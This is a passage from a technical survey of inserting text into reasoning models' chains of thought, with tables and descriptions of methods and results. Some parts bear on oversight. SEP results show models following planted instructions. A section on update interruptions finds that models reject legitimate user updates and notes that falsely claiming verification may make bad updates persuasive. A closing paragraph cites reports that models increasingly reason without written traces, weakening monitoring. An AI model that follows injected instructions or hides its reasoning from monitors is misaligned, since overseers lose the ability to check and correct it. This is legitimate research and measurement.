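| R1-Qwen-7B | 55.1 | 61.0 | 61.0 | 62.9 | 57.6 | 57.6 | 60.8 | 62.6 |
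| R1-Qwen-14B | 70.4 | 72.8 | 75.4 | 74.3 | 34.0 | 38.4 | 38.4 | 41.8 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 70.4 | 75.2 | 77.1 | 77.6 | 34.8 | 46.2 | 50.2 | 66.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.3 | 81.3 | 82.3 | 82.4 | 22.2 | 36.2 | 31.4 | 43.4 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 56.6 | 62.9 | 65.4 | 66.2 | 44.8 | 48.0 | 53.8 | 57.0 |

On IFEval, most of the gain came from repeating the requirement, regardless of where the reminder appeared. Moving the reminder from the prompt to the reasoning added at most 2.6 points, or about 14 prompts, and made no difference for the 7B model. A 70B Llama model scored 1.7 points higher with the reminder in the prompt. On SEP, the two reminders differed in wording as well as position, and QwQ-32B did better with the one in the prompt. Using both gave the highest score in nine of the ten comparisons. The combination helped R1-Qwen-32B most on SEP, although the model still followed a third of the planted instructions.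 The reminders had little effect on how well the models did their main task.

#### Refusing unsafe requests

To make the models safer, the group inserted "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant" into their reasoning. It tested this on XSTest, which contains 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" Without the sentence, the three R1-Qwen models refused fewer than 20% of the harmful requests. Adding it raised their refusal rates by about 40 percentage points. The 14B and 32B models still answered almost as many harmless requests as before, but the number the 7B model answered fell more. On SORRY-Bench, which covers a wider range of unsafe requests, combining the sentence with a standard safety prompt raised the 32B model's refusal rate to about 87%, nearly 20 points higher than with the prompt alone.

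A longer, more detailed safety instruction led to more refusals, including refusals of harmless requests. Moving the short sentence to the middle or end of the reasoning made it less effective. The group suspects that a model becomes harder to redirect after it has reasoned in the wrong direction for a long time. If that is also true of mathematics, interventions on stalled traces would be less effective because they come late. But a safety reminder is useful from the start, whereas advice about a stall can't be written until the model stalls.

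#### The attention analysis

To explain these results, the group mapped a model's attention while it worked on a safety benchmark. As its reasoning went on, the model attended mainly to its earlier reasoning and very little to the prompt. A sentence inserted into the reasoning therefore received much more attention than a reminder in the prompt.

This is a plausible reason to put guidance in the trace, but it isn't proof, because a token can receive a lot of attention without changing the output. The attention maps also don't explain why, on IFEval, a reminder in the prompt worked nearly as well as one in the reasoning.

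### Choosing a sentence as the reasoning unfolds

Test-time Prompt Intervention, or PI, steers the model throughout the trace. It has three modules:

1. The When module checks each paragraph break. If the entropy of the next token is above 0.3, which means that the model is unsure how to begin the next step, the program intervenes.
2. The How module generates three versions of the next step. One has no inserted text, one begins "Okay, moving on." and one begins "So, putting it all together".
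3. The Which module scores the three versions, keeps the best and deletes the others.

The score for a version *S* is

*P*(*S*) = 0.6 × norm(1/PPL) + 0.4 × norm(*R*)

where "norm" puts the two quantities on a common scale. PPL is perplexity, which is low when the model found each token in the step likely. Choosing by perplexity alone can favour repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. *R* is meant to measure the depth of the reasoning. The program compares the model's predictions at three earlier layers with those at its last layer, and a larger difference gives a higher *R*. The assumption is that copying or restating text requires little work in the later layers, while a real inference requires more.

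In one trace, the model looks for the smallest positive perfect cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers. By the fifteenth step it has the answer, 27. The program intervenes there because the probabilities for the next word are split between "Another" (57%), "Therefore" (24%) and "So" (19%). Without guidance, the model sets out to test small cubes again. When the program inserts "Okay, moving on.", the model states the answer and ends its reasoning, and this version gets the highest score.

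Another example shows why the program doesn't intervene when the model is confident about how to begin its next step. The model was certain to begin with "So" and, without intervention, did a correct calculation. When the researchers forced it to begin with "So, putting it all together", it went back over the definition of a hexagon instead of summarising.

#### Results

The group tested PI on four mathematics and two science benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy and the length of the final trace as a percentage of its usual length.

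| Model | Accuracy without PI | Accuracy with PI | Length with PI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 71.1 | 72.9 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.8 | 74.3 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.5 | 75.8 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.1 | 77.6 | 47.4 |

The lengths exclude the versions that PI discards. With those included, Qwen3-8B generated 77% of its usual number of tokens on GPQA-Diamond and 90% on MATH-500. PI still cut the average wait for an answer on GPQA-Diamond from 715 seconds to 339.

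Some of the accuracy gain may come from traces finishing within the 16,384-token limit. Qwen3-8B gained 5.2 points on OlympiadBench, where its unguided traces were longest, but no more than 1.6 on any other test. The gain also depended on the scoring rule used to choose among the results. Without *R*, PI shortened the traces by about as much, but average accuracy fell to 74.4%, roughly the same as with no intervention.

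Yang and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on two benchmarks for what they call hallucination. On GSM-NoOp, which adds an irrelevant remark to grade-school word problems, PI raised accuracy from 82.5% to 85.0%. On TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, PI raised accuracy on questions with one correct option from 56.0% to 58.3%, or to 59.1% when "Wait, let me verify." was available as an additional opening.

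The same opening lowered Qwen3-8B's average on the mathematics and science tests from 75.8% to 74.9%. An opening that went straight to the final answer lowered the average to 71.0% and the GPQA-Diamond score from 58.6% to 46.5%. A prompt to conclude is useful when the model already has the answer, but otherwise it forces the model to guess.

PI's standard version never suggests another approach. The model can still change course in the continuation without inserted text, but this only takes effect if that continuation is selected. PI is therefore better suited to a model that keeps rechecking its work than to one that is persisting with a bad plan.

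### Training a controller to choose

MetaCtrl gives the choice of sentence to a second, smaller model. The controller has 4 billion parameters, and the reasoning model's weights never change. Whenever a paragraph ends with a full stop or a question mark, the program pauses and the controller picks one of four actions:

| Action | Inserted text |
|---|---|
| Continue | None |
| Fast Think | "Let's keep only the essential derivation", followed by a request for speed and no repetition |
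| Skip Think | "Let's solve this directly with the minimum necessary reasoning", followed by a request to answer straight away |
| Stop Think | "The reasoning is sufficient; state only the final conclusion briefly", followed by an instruction to close the reasoning immediately |

Wen and colleagues trained the controller on 7,500 mathematics problems, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the reasoning model. The training method is a variant of GRPO, the technique behind Think-with-Me. For each problem, the two models produce eight solutions together. A wrong answer earns −1. A correct answer of length *L* earns

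1 + 0.5 × (*L*max − *L*)/(*L*max − *L*min)

where *L*max and *L*min are the lengths of the longest and shortest correct solutions in the group. If the correct solutions had 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, they would earn 1.5, 1.25 and 1. Since length counts only among correct answers, a quick wrong answer earns no more than a slow one.

Training mainly taught the controller not to intervene. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, the untrained controller chose Fast Think 86.9% of the time and Continue 0.6%. After training, it chose Continue 77.2% of the time. In one trace about the fifth roots of unity, the unguided model found the answer and then confirmed it by several other methods, using 7,043 tokens. When the controller chose Fast Think once and Stop Think at the end, the model finished in 957 tokens.

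#### How much it helped

Averaged over three mathematics tests and GPQA-Diamond, the controller raised the 7B model's accuracy from 53.3% to 59.0% and shortened its output by 47.3%. (The abstract gives a gain of 4.7 points and a reduction of 53.3%, apparently for a different set of tests.) Without further training, the same controller raised Qwen3-8B's average from 67.0% to 70.5% and Qwen3-14B's from 71.0% to 74.1%, while halving the length of their output. It left the accuracy of a 32B R1 model almost unchanged. Even with the controller running on the same GPU, the Qwen3 models answered in about half the usual time or less.

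The reductions in length are more convincing than the gains in accuracy. Wen and colleagues took many of their comparison figures from other papers, apparently including those for the unguided models. The largest gain was on GPQA-Diamond, where the unguided model scored 32.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Much of that gain could come from more traces reaching a usable answer.

The AIME 2024 result is also doubtful. The controller raised the 7B model's score from 50.0% to 56.7%, the equivalent of solving two more problems. The group also tested eight variants, with different rewards, different pause points, an additional action or a smaller controller. All eight scored 44.0% or less, below the unguided model. One of them beat the standard version on three of the other four tests, so that variant wasn't a poor controller in general. The standard version may have been lucky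 on AIME.

One of the variants added a Check action, which lowered accuracy and made the output longer, just as a verification prompt had lowered PI's average in mathematics and science. Another paused the model at transition words, where pausing had worked best for Think-with-Me. That lowered MATH-500 accuracy to 71.2%, compared with 85.2% for the unguided model. The type of guidance may explain the different results. Think-with-Me's evaluator could respond to a "wait" with a correction, while MetaCtrl's sentences can only hurry the model along, even when it may be about to find its mistake.

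Larger models did worse as controllers when they had only the written instructions, without training. The 7B model's MATH-500 score fell to 76.4% with GPT-5.6 Luna as the controller and to 84.6%, slightly below the unguided score, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A developer who uses a strong model to supervise a weaker one should therefore expect too many interruptions at first.

Like PI, MetaCtrl has no action for changing the approach. It can stop a model from repeating itself, and shorter reasoning sometimes avoids an error. But if the model's plan is wrong, all three of MetaCtrl's sentences encourage the model to finish that plan faster.

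### Searching for a sequence of strategies

Zhang and colleagues offer a wider choice. Their system, AutoMR, can prompt a model to take the next step, reflect, explore another approach, break the problem down, summarise, recall relevant knowledge or answer. It chooses as follows:

1. Before each new step, a small neural network goes back through the earlier steps, from the latest to the question itself. For each one, it either picks a strategy or leaves the step out.
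2. The program inserts the prompts for the chosen strategies, and the language model writes the new step. The step can draw on several earlier ones, for example by summarising two separate lines of reasoning.
3. If the network leaves out every earlier step, the model gives its answer.

The resulting plan is a graph, which the group calls a skeleton. The group trains only the small network. It earns +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and training makes the choices behind correct answers more likely:

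θ ← θ + η × *r* × ∇ log *P*(skeleton | question)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, *r* is the reward and η sets the size of each adjustment. The full algorithm averages this over many questions and skeletons.

The group compared choosing strategies during the reasoning with choosing them beforehand. The table shows accuracy in percent for two small instruction-tuned models, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. "Science" is a set of multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

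| How the strategies are chosen | MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B | MATH-500, Qwen2.5-3B | Science, Llama-3.2-3B | Science, Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 36.8 | 61.6 | 31.5 | 41.6 |
| One skeleton for every question | 37.2 | 60.2 | 37.3 | 43.9 |
| A skeleton for each question, fixed in advance | 50.0 | 66.2 | 45.7 | 47.1 |
| Chosen step by step | 50.2 | 69.6 | 48.9 | 49.4 |

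On MATH-500, using the same skeleton for every question worked no better than ordinary reasoning. Matching the skeleton to the question produced most of the improvement. Adjusting the skeleton in response to the reasoning added 0.2 to 3.4 points.

These two models don't produce the long traces in which impasses usually develop. The group also tried AutoMR on Qwen3-8B, which does produce them. On MATH-500, the gain was 4.4 points with a limit of about 2,000 tokens, but only 1.2 with a limit of about 128,000. AutoMR seems to help mostly by making better use of a small token budget, so it may do less for a model that has plenty of tokens left and is still stuck.

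### The prompt as a baseline

Guidance in the prompt is easier to add and works with closed models, so inserting a sentence into the reasoning is worth the extra work only if it helps more. The evidence on prompt guidance is mixed. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning*, guidance placed before the reasoning raised the scores of high-capability models by 5.3 points. On TopoBench, a set of puzzles, models mostly did not follow strategy advice in the prompt.

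The two results may differ because of the models, the problems or the advice itself. The attention maps also suggest that advice in the prompt may lose influence as the trace grows, which could explain the difference. If so, such advice should help more with short solutions than with long puzzles, and repeating it later might restore its effect. None of these experiments tests this directly. A direct test would give the same advice to two groups of traces, in the prompt for one and at a detected stall for the other.

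The available comparisons suggest that inserting guidance mid-reasoning helps only a little when the guidance could have been written in advance. On IFEval, moving a reminder into the reasoning added at most 2.6 points, and in AutoMR, choosing strategies step by step added at most 3.4. A developer should therefore put general advice in the prompt and save insertions for guidance that depends on the reasoning so far, such as a reminder of which approaches the model has already tried.

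### Drafting an insertion

For a stalled proof or puzzle, a developer could draft the sentence like this:

1. List what the trace has established and what it has only tried.
2. Choose a step that fits the stall. A model that keeps changing methods may need to finish one of them, and a model that repeats a failing method may need a different one. Suggest a conclusion only if the trace already contains an answer.
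3. Write one or two first-person sentences that end with a question or the start of the next step.
4. Check each claim against the question and the trace. If a claim is uncertain, turn it into a question or make it conditional.
5. Insert the text at the end of a paragraph, where it won't cut a calculation in half.

Suppose that a model has to decide whether nine strips, each one square wide and four squares long, can cover a 6 × 6 board. In this invented trace, it has been placing strips for some time:

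> A strip along the top row leaves two squares, so I fill those with vertical strips. Then there is a gap further down … That fails. Let me start from the other corner … Two squares are left over again. Let me go back to the first corner …

The trace has established only that certain arrangements fail. The model is repeating one method, so it needs another. "Let me try a different approach" would be too vague, because starting from a third corner might seem different enough. "No covering exists, so I should prove that" would be specific, but a developer who hasn't solved the puzzle can't be sure it's true. A conditional sentence and a question avoid both problems:

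> … Let me go back to the first corner … **So far I have only shown that some arrangements fail. If no covering exists, something must rule out every arrangement at once. What do all the strips have in common, wherever they lie?** Each strip covers four squares in a line. Suppose I number the top row 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1 and start each new row one number later. Then every strip covers one square of each number, so nine strips would cover nine of each. But the board has ten 1s and eight 3s, so no covering exists.

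The inserted text doesn't mention numbering the squares, so the model still has to find the key idea. If the model goes back to placing strips, the developer could suggest looking for a way to number or colour the board. That hint would be more likely to work but would give away more of the solution.

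## When the model ignores or overreacts to the insertion

In the invented strip puzzle at the end of the previous section, the program inserts a question and the model answers it. Real models often fail to use the inserted text in their later reasoning, which is called uptake. They may keep reasoning against a correct hint, or follow a bad one uncritically. An inserted request for speed can make them abandon their reasoning.

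### Rejecting a correct solution

The strongest possible hint is the full solution. Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, inserted it into traces on AIME 2024. They used a 70B Llama model and a 7B Qwen model, both distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and DeepScaleR-1.5B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The experiment worked as follows:

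1. The model wrote a normal trace, which the researchers split into "thoughts" wherever it wrote "Wait" or "Alternatively".
2. They cut the trace after each thought in turn and added the reference solution, including the answer.
3. To make the solution look like the model's own work, they put "Alternatively," in front of it, or "Okay, so" if the model hadn't written anything yet.
4. The model continued from there without further guidance.

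All the models often kept writing at length after the inserted solution, although a model that recognised it could have answered almost at once. They frequently doubted the solution or discarded it. On problem II-15, whose answer is 315, none of them confidently reached the right answer. Almost 3,000 tokens after the inserted solution, one model wrote "I think the initial calculation of 315 might be correct", and gave lack of time as a reason to settle for it.

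The researchers saw stable acceptance only twice. In the case they describe, DeepScaleR-1.5B accepted the solution consistently once its trace contained 17 thoughts of its own. They suggest that the model needed to work on the problem before it could make sense of the solution. If that is common, even a correct hint can come too early.

The study is small and presented as preliminary. It covers one 30-problem exam and gives no overall rate of doubt or rejection, only the word "frequently" and a few individual cases. Its main measure, the number of tokens written after the insertion, is ambiguous because a model that carefully checks a solution before accepting it also writes a lot. The insertion was also thinly disguised, with a single familiar word introducing a finished solution that probably read quite differently from the hesitant reasoning around it.

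### Recognising bad text but following it anyway

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested the reverse case. They gave five R1-Distill models, from 7B to 70B, four kinds of unhelpful reasoning on questions from five mathematics, science and coding tests. In one experiment, the models only had to judge whether the text was helpful. In the other, the researchers placed the same text at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue from there.

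| Kind of text | What it contains | When asked to judge it | When it was in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | Filler such as "Let me check that", with no facts | Models recognised it most easily | Accuracy fell |
| Irrelevant | Reasoning about a completely different question | Large models were nearly perfect | Accuracy fell sharply |
| Misdirecting | Reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question | Most models usually recognised it | Accuracy fell sharply if the text was complete |
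| Incorrect | A failed attempt at the right question | Models often missed the error | Accuracy fell sharply |

In the worst case, a model lost 92% of its original accuracy. Larger models were better judges but didn't recover more reliably. When the researchers inserted only the first tenth of an irrelevant thought, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. Smaller models also tended to do better in two other families, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep.

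The group read 30 successes and 30 failures of the 70B model after these short irrelevant insertions. In 16 of the successes, the model detected during its reasoning that it was working on the wrong question. In nine, it returned to the right question only when writing its answer, and in five it was right by chance. In 28 of the failures, it carried on with the inserted topic. In 29 of the 30 failures, it reconsidered at least once but checked only details of the irrelevant reasoning.

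Explicit cues helped only partly. Telling the models in the prompt to look for mistakes changed accuracy by −5 to +2 percentage points. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the bad text raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for incorrect and complete misdirecting thoughts, and by 2 to 13 points for the other kinds. Even then, accuracy on those first two kinds was at most about half of what the models achieved without the bad text.

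Differences in wording may explain some of the gap between the two experiments. In the judging task, the model got a specific question, such as whether the text had solved the given question or a different one, whereas "Let me think again" is as vague as "Wait". Inserting "Am I still answering the question I was asked?" might therefore work better, but Yang and colleagues didn't test that.

### Recovering from small disruptions

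A later study found models to be much more robust. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, began with correct traces from nine open-weight models on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems. They cut each trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and made one of seven changes:

- They added a correct step written by another model.
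- They paraphrased the whole trace so far.
- They scattered random characters through the last step.
- They replaced the last step with a paragraph from Wikipedia.
- They added a wrong step.
- They inserted a false mathematical fact.
- They replaced the last step with the opening of reasoning on an unrelated topic.

Each model then continued its own altered trace eight times, and the researchers counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five continuations were right. Most models scored close to perfect in most conditions. Scores were lower mainly for the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and when the change came early in the trace. Paraphrasing caused the most consistent drop in accuracy, even though it preserved the content.

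One problem asks for a two-digit number. Putting a 5 in front of it gives a three-digit number 12 less than nine times the original. When the researchers added the correct statement that the new number is 500 plus the old one, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct" and explained why. When they added a false rule about multiplying by nine, it wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the question. This is ideal behaviour, because the model checked both statements and kept only the true one.

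Recovery made the traces longer. The table shows the change in length as a percentage of the original trace, not counting the inserted text.

| Change to the trace | Range for eight models | Phi-4-reasoning-plus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step from another model | 0 to +14 | +404 |
| Paraphrase of the trace so far | −62 to +238 | +331 |
| Random characters | +6 to +111 | +502 |
| Wikipedia paragraph | +53 to +665 | +625 |
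| Wrong step | +9 to +32 | +390 |
| False fact | +11 to +66 | +392 |
| Unrelated reasoning | +21 to +146 | +441 |

The Wikipedia paragraph lengthened every model's trace by more than 50%. Paraphrasing shortened the traces of three models by about 60% and those of four others by 22% to 44%, but it lengthened those of the remaining two. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote about five times as much even after a correct step, so something about resuming an interrupted trace may be enough to make it write more. A developer can check for this by stopping a trace and resuming it with nothing added.

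#### Doubt as a means of recovery

The group also had a language model label sentences that expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. These made up about 15% of sentences in undisturbed traces. The share rose immediately after every change except paraphrasing and returned to normal within about five sentences. After paraphrasing, it stayed below 8%. The paraphrase had removed most of the hedging, and the models continued in the same assured tone. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt helps models to recover. If so, a long, confident insertion could make a model check its later work less, even if the insertion is entirely true.

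Adding "Wait" after the change helped most when the inserted text was off topic. On the logic problems, when unrelated reasoning was inserted at the 10% mark, adding "Wait" raised the share of problems on which models were robust by 20.5 percentage points. For the other changes, the gain was at most about 3 points. It was below 1 point after a wrong step, partly because models already recovered from most wrong steps.

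#### Why the two studies disagree

Yang and colleagues put the inserted text at the very start, so the model had no reasoning of its own to return to. Some of their insertions were complete traces that ended with a final answer, which makes the model likely to stop. von Recum and colleagues usually changed a single step in an otherwise correct trace, and they used only problems that all the models had already solved. Their results show that a model can return to a good line of reasoning after a disturbance, but a model at an impasse may not have one.

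### When resisting bad text means resisting good text

A model that ignored everything inserted into its reasoning trace would be perfectly robust, but hints could not help it. Whether robustness makes hints less effective depends on how the model achieves it.

Suppose that a model can properly check a share *k* of all insertions. Among these, it accepts the good ones and rejects the bad ones. It can't judge the rest, so it accepts them at a fixed rate *t*, whether they are good or bad. Then

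uptake of good text = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *t*

uptake of bad text = (1 − *k*) × *t*

With *k* = 0.2 and *t* = 0.5, the model uses 60% of good insertions and 40% of bad ones. If we make it more suspicious by lowering *t* to 0.1, it uses only 8% of bad insertions, but also only 28% of good ones. If we instead make it better at checking by raising *k* to 0.8 and keeping *t* at 0.5, it uses 10% of bad insertions and 90% of good ones. These last two models would look about equally robust in a test that inserted only bad text.

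The value of *k* is probably high on problems that a model can already solve, such as those in von Recum and colleagues' study, and much lower at an impasse, where the model lacks the idea that the hint supplies. That would explain why a model can correct a false statement in one study and argue against a correct solution in another.

A further test by von Recum and colleagues suggests that good text alone doesn't make up for a weak model. They had one model continue another's trace after a change at the 30% mark. QwQ-32B was robust on 97.1% of problems when it continued the 1.5B model's traces. The 1.5B model was robust on 67.1% when it continued QwQ-32B's traces, hardly more than the 65.3% with its own. A well-chosen hint could still help more, because it would address a particular difficulty, which the opening of a trace doesn't.

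A developer can't easily raise *k* for a given model, but can choose hints that are easier to check. In the two-digit problem, the hint "500 + *n* = 9*n* − 12" restates the question in a form the model can check term by term. A full solution has many steps, and the model may stumble over any of them.

### Changing the task while the model is working

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, inserted text that is always correct and that the model has to use. They altered problems from GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME and LiveCodeBench, let a model start on the altered version, and then inserted an update that restored the original problem. In one coding problem, the update changes the range of a jury's scores from 0–*y* to 1–*y*. The main experiments used Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2, with interruptions at set points between 10% and 90% of the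 original trace.

Accuracy fell by up to 60%, and generally fell most when the update came late. Many failures came from what the paper calls self-doubt, in which the model doubts the update and continues with the old version of the task, even though the system prompt had warned that updates might arrive. GPT-5 classified about 80% of the errors after an update at the 30% mark as self-doubt. gpt-oss-20B rarely made this kind of error.

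The remedy was a few sentences in the model's own voice. The program inserted "I have received an update from the user" before the update. After the update, it inserted "I have verified that the update is provided by the user" and a statement that the model would now revise its reasoning. This guidance eliminated the problem on GSM8K and MATH-500 and reduced it on AIME and LiveCodeBench. A paraphrase worked about as well. With the guidance, finishing an interrupted trace usually took fewer tokens than starting again.

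Closing the reasoning and sending the update as a new user message worked slightly less well than the guided insertion, but better than inserting the update without guidance. This suggests that the source of new information needs to be clear. An unexplained fact in the model's own reasoning could be a mistake, and in this experiment it also contradicted the prompt, which still contained the old version. Most hints for a stalled trace don't contradict the question, so the model should be less likely to reject them.

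In the earlier formula, the guidance seems to raise *t* but not *k*. It presents the text as reliable but doesn't help the model check it. The same guidance would presumably make a false update more persuasive too, though Wu and colleagues didn't test any. Developers should therefore claim that something has been verified only when it has.

### Panic after a request for speed

The same study also inserted a sentence, again in the model's voice, saying that the user wanted an answer as soon as possible. Accuracy stayed about the same on easy problems but fell by up to 30% on AIME and LiveCodeBench, mostly because Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20B sometimes stopped reasoning almost immediately. The request had little effect on Magistral, which wrote about as much as before.

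Wu and colleagues call this "panic" and define it as ending the reasoning after using less than 1% of the remaining token limit. With 30,000 tokens left, that would be fewer than 300. In the main text, they attribute up to 80% of the lost accuracy to panic. In a figure caption, they attribute to it over 90% of the new errors at the 30% mark.

In one example, gpt-oss-20B was working out the chance that a lottery player had won the grand prize, given that she had won something. It had found that 115 of the 210 possible draws win a prize and that one wins the grand prize, so the chance is 1/115. The model was rechecking the count when the request arrived. It immediately closed its reasoning and worked through the counts again in its answer, but wrote 1/105 in the last line.

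Asking a model to hurry late in a trace can backfire in a different way. When interrupted at the 90% mark, some models wrote more than they would have otherwise, because they spent tokens discussing the request. MetaCtrl's "Fast Think" and "Skip Think" sentences are similar requests, which may be one reason its controller had to learn to use them sparingly.

### Reasoning that continues after a forced stop

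A program can also end the reasoning by inserting the end-of-thinking marker, as budget forcing does at its token limit. In Wu and colleagues' tests, accuracy was usually higher the later the marker was inserted, so the unfinished traces were still useful. But after early stops on hard problems, the answers were sometimes up to ten times their normal length. The models had moved their reasoning into the answer, which Wu and colleagues call leakage. On programming tasks, they put reasoning such as "So I'm stuck again" in code comments.

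Forcing a particular answer format shortened answers to mathematics problems but lowered accuracy. In one problem, Qwen3-1.7B had to give a person's age immediately. It wrote 12, then explained its reasoning step by step and reached the correct answer, 24.

Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, counted how often a model produces a second end-of-thinking marker after one is inserted, which shows that it hadn't treated the first as the end. They used two published methods for stopping reasoning early. DEER stops when the model's confidence in a trial answer is high, and DynaSoR stops when successive trial answers agree. The table shows the percentage of traces with a second marker, averaged over five tests.

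| Model | DEER | DynaSoR |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16.3 | 28.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9 | 22.8 |

For the 14B R1 model on MATH-500 with DEER, this never happened when the model ended its reasoning on its own. Its rate rose with the share of reasoning that the program cut, reaching about 40% when the program cut over 90%. The text before the second marker contained nearly all the "Waits" and was longer when the program had cut more.

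The group traced part of the problem to attention. When they increased later tokens' attention to the inserted marker, the 14B R1 model produced fewer second markers and shorter answers. They then compared this with simpler remedies that don't require access to the model's internals. These results are for the same model with DEER.

| Method | Accuracy | Traces with a second marker (%) | Average answer length (tokens) |
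|---|---|---|---|
| Marker alone | 73.3 | 16.3 | 1,252 |
| Extra attention to the marker | 75.1 | 3.8 | 667 |
| Two markers in a row | 73.3 | 4.4 | 761 |
| Transition phrase before the marker | 74.6 | 0.1 | 444 |
| Template for a boxed answer after the marker | 74.2 | 1.6 | 136 |
| Marker, with any second marker blocked | 69.4 | 0.0 | 2,189 |

The transition phrase is the best general choice because it works for any kind of question and almost eliminates the problem. Blocking the second marker is the worst option because the model keeps reasoning but can't signal that it has finished.

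But suppressing leakage can also lower accuracy. Extra attention to the marker lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 79.8% on the 99 MATH-500 problems where the 14B model had resumed its reasoning, though it raised accuracy from 86.3% to 89.5% on the other 401. Koh and colleagues explain that the leaked reasoning partly replaced what the program had cut. A model that resumes after a forced stop may have been stopped too soon.

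### What to look for and what to try

A developer can recognise most of these failures by reading the text just after the insertion. Some of the remedies in this table have been tested, and others are reasonable guesses from the same evidence.

| Failure | How it shows in the trace | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | The model calls the text a mistake, or returns to its old method without using it | State where the information comes from, or replace a full solution with one claim that the model can check |
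| Endless checking | The model derives the inserted result again and again without moving on | Insert one specific check, followed by the start of the next step |
| Distraction | The model continues the inserted topic, and its "Waits" concern only details | Delete the text, restate the question and ask whether the reasoning addresses it |
| Panic | The end-of-thinking marker appears within a few hundred tokens, with work unfinished | Remove any mention of time, ask for the next step and briefly block the marker |
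| Leakage | The answer contains "Wait", long code comments or a second marker | Add a transition phrase, or let the model reason for longer |

If a model keeps rejecting sound hints, a developer can also rewrite them in the model's own style or suppress the words it uses to change the subject. Training can help too. In Think-with-Me, feedback made the model perform worse until the model was trained to use it.

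### Reasoning that isn't written down

These signs assume that the trace reflects how the model reaches its answer, which is only partly true. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four open-weight models. On GSM8K, the three R1 models left the error uncorrected in the trace but still gave the correct final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They corrected it visibly in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected the error visibly in 42.7% of cases and reached the correct answer without a visible correction in 20.1%.

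Phan and colleagues attribute this to a hidden ability to detect mistakes. They found a direction in the models' activations that corresponds to this ability, and strengthening it made the models better at finding errors. The effect almost disappeared in ordinary traces, where a wrong conclusion nearly always led to a wrong answer. Still, a developer can't assume that a model has accepted an insertion just because the trace repeats it.

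The strongest models may need the trace even less. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a December post from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. One is their reliance on written reasoning, since frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without any. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra could, without written working, solve mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was problems that would take about 6 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the post, say some changes have come faster than they expected.

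Editing the text should therefore have less effect on such models, because less of the work passes through it. This is an inference, since the institute studied monitoring, not inserted guidance. It also applies least to the problems on which models get stuck. A model is unlikely to get stuck on a problem it can solve without writing anything down, and one that needs tens of thousands of tokens is probably still relying on what it writes.

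## Cutting back a stalled trace and resuming with a hint

Most of the insertions described so far leave the failed reasoning in place, where it still influences what the model writes next. SPLICE, which Mahdavi and colleagues built, deletes the failed part before adding a hint. They use it to produce training data. A demonstrator model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, reasons about each problem, and a tutor compares this reasoning with a human-written reference solution and writes the hints. Gemini 2.5 Pro does the tutor's hardest jobs, and cheaper Gemini 2.5 models do the rest. The student model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, takes no part in this process and learns from the finished traces afterwards.

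### One pass through the loop

Before the demonstrator starts, the tutor breaks the reference solution into an ordered list of small steps. Each iteration then runs as follows:

1. The demonstrator extends its trace by up to 16,000 tokens. If it hasn't finished a solution by then, it carries on in the next iteration.
2. The tutor judges the finished solution five times, without seeing the trace. If all five verdicts are positive, the trace goes into the dataset.
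3. Otherwise, the tutor marks each step on its list as correct, incorrect or missing, and the program counts the correct ones. If the count is no higher than the best so far, the iteration is a stall.
4. The program sets the hint level, which starts at 0 and can't go above 4. A stall raises it by one, and progress lowers it by one.
5. The program deletes everything after the last constructive paragraph of the trace. A paragraph is constructive if, for example, it derives a correct step, sets a useful subgoal or identifies an error. Summaries, repeated mistakes and premature conclusions don't count.
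6. The tutor writes a hint about the first step that isn't yet correct and rewrites it in the demonstrator's style. The program appends it, and the demonstrator resumes.

The loop runs for at most 15 iterations. It compares each count with the best so far, not just the previous one, because counts can fall for reasons unrelated to the hint, such as an inconsistent verdict from the tutor. If the counts were 4, 2 and 3, comparing the 3 only with the 2 would suggest progress, even though 3 is below the earlier 4.

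The tutor steps in only after the demonstrator has written a solution. A model that is still going in circles in its reasoning gets no hint, but a separate check cuts off repeated passages and ends the reasoning.

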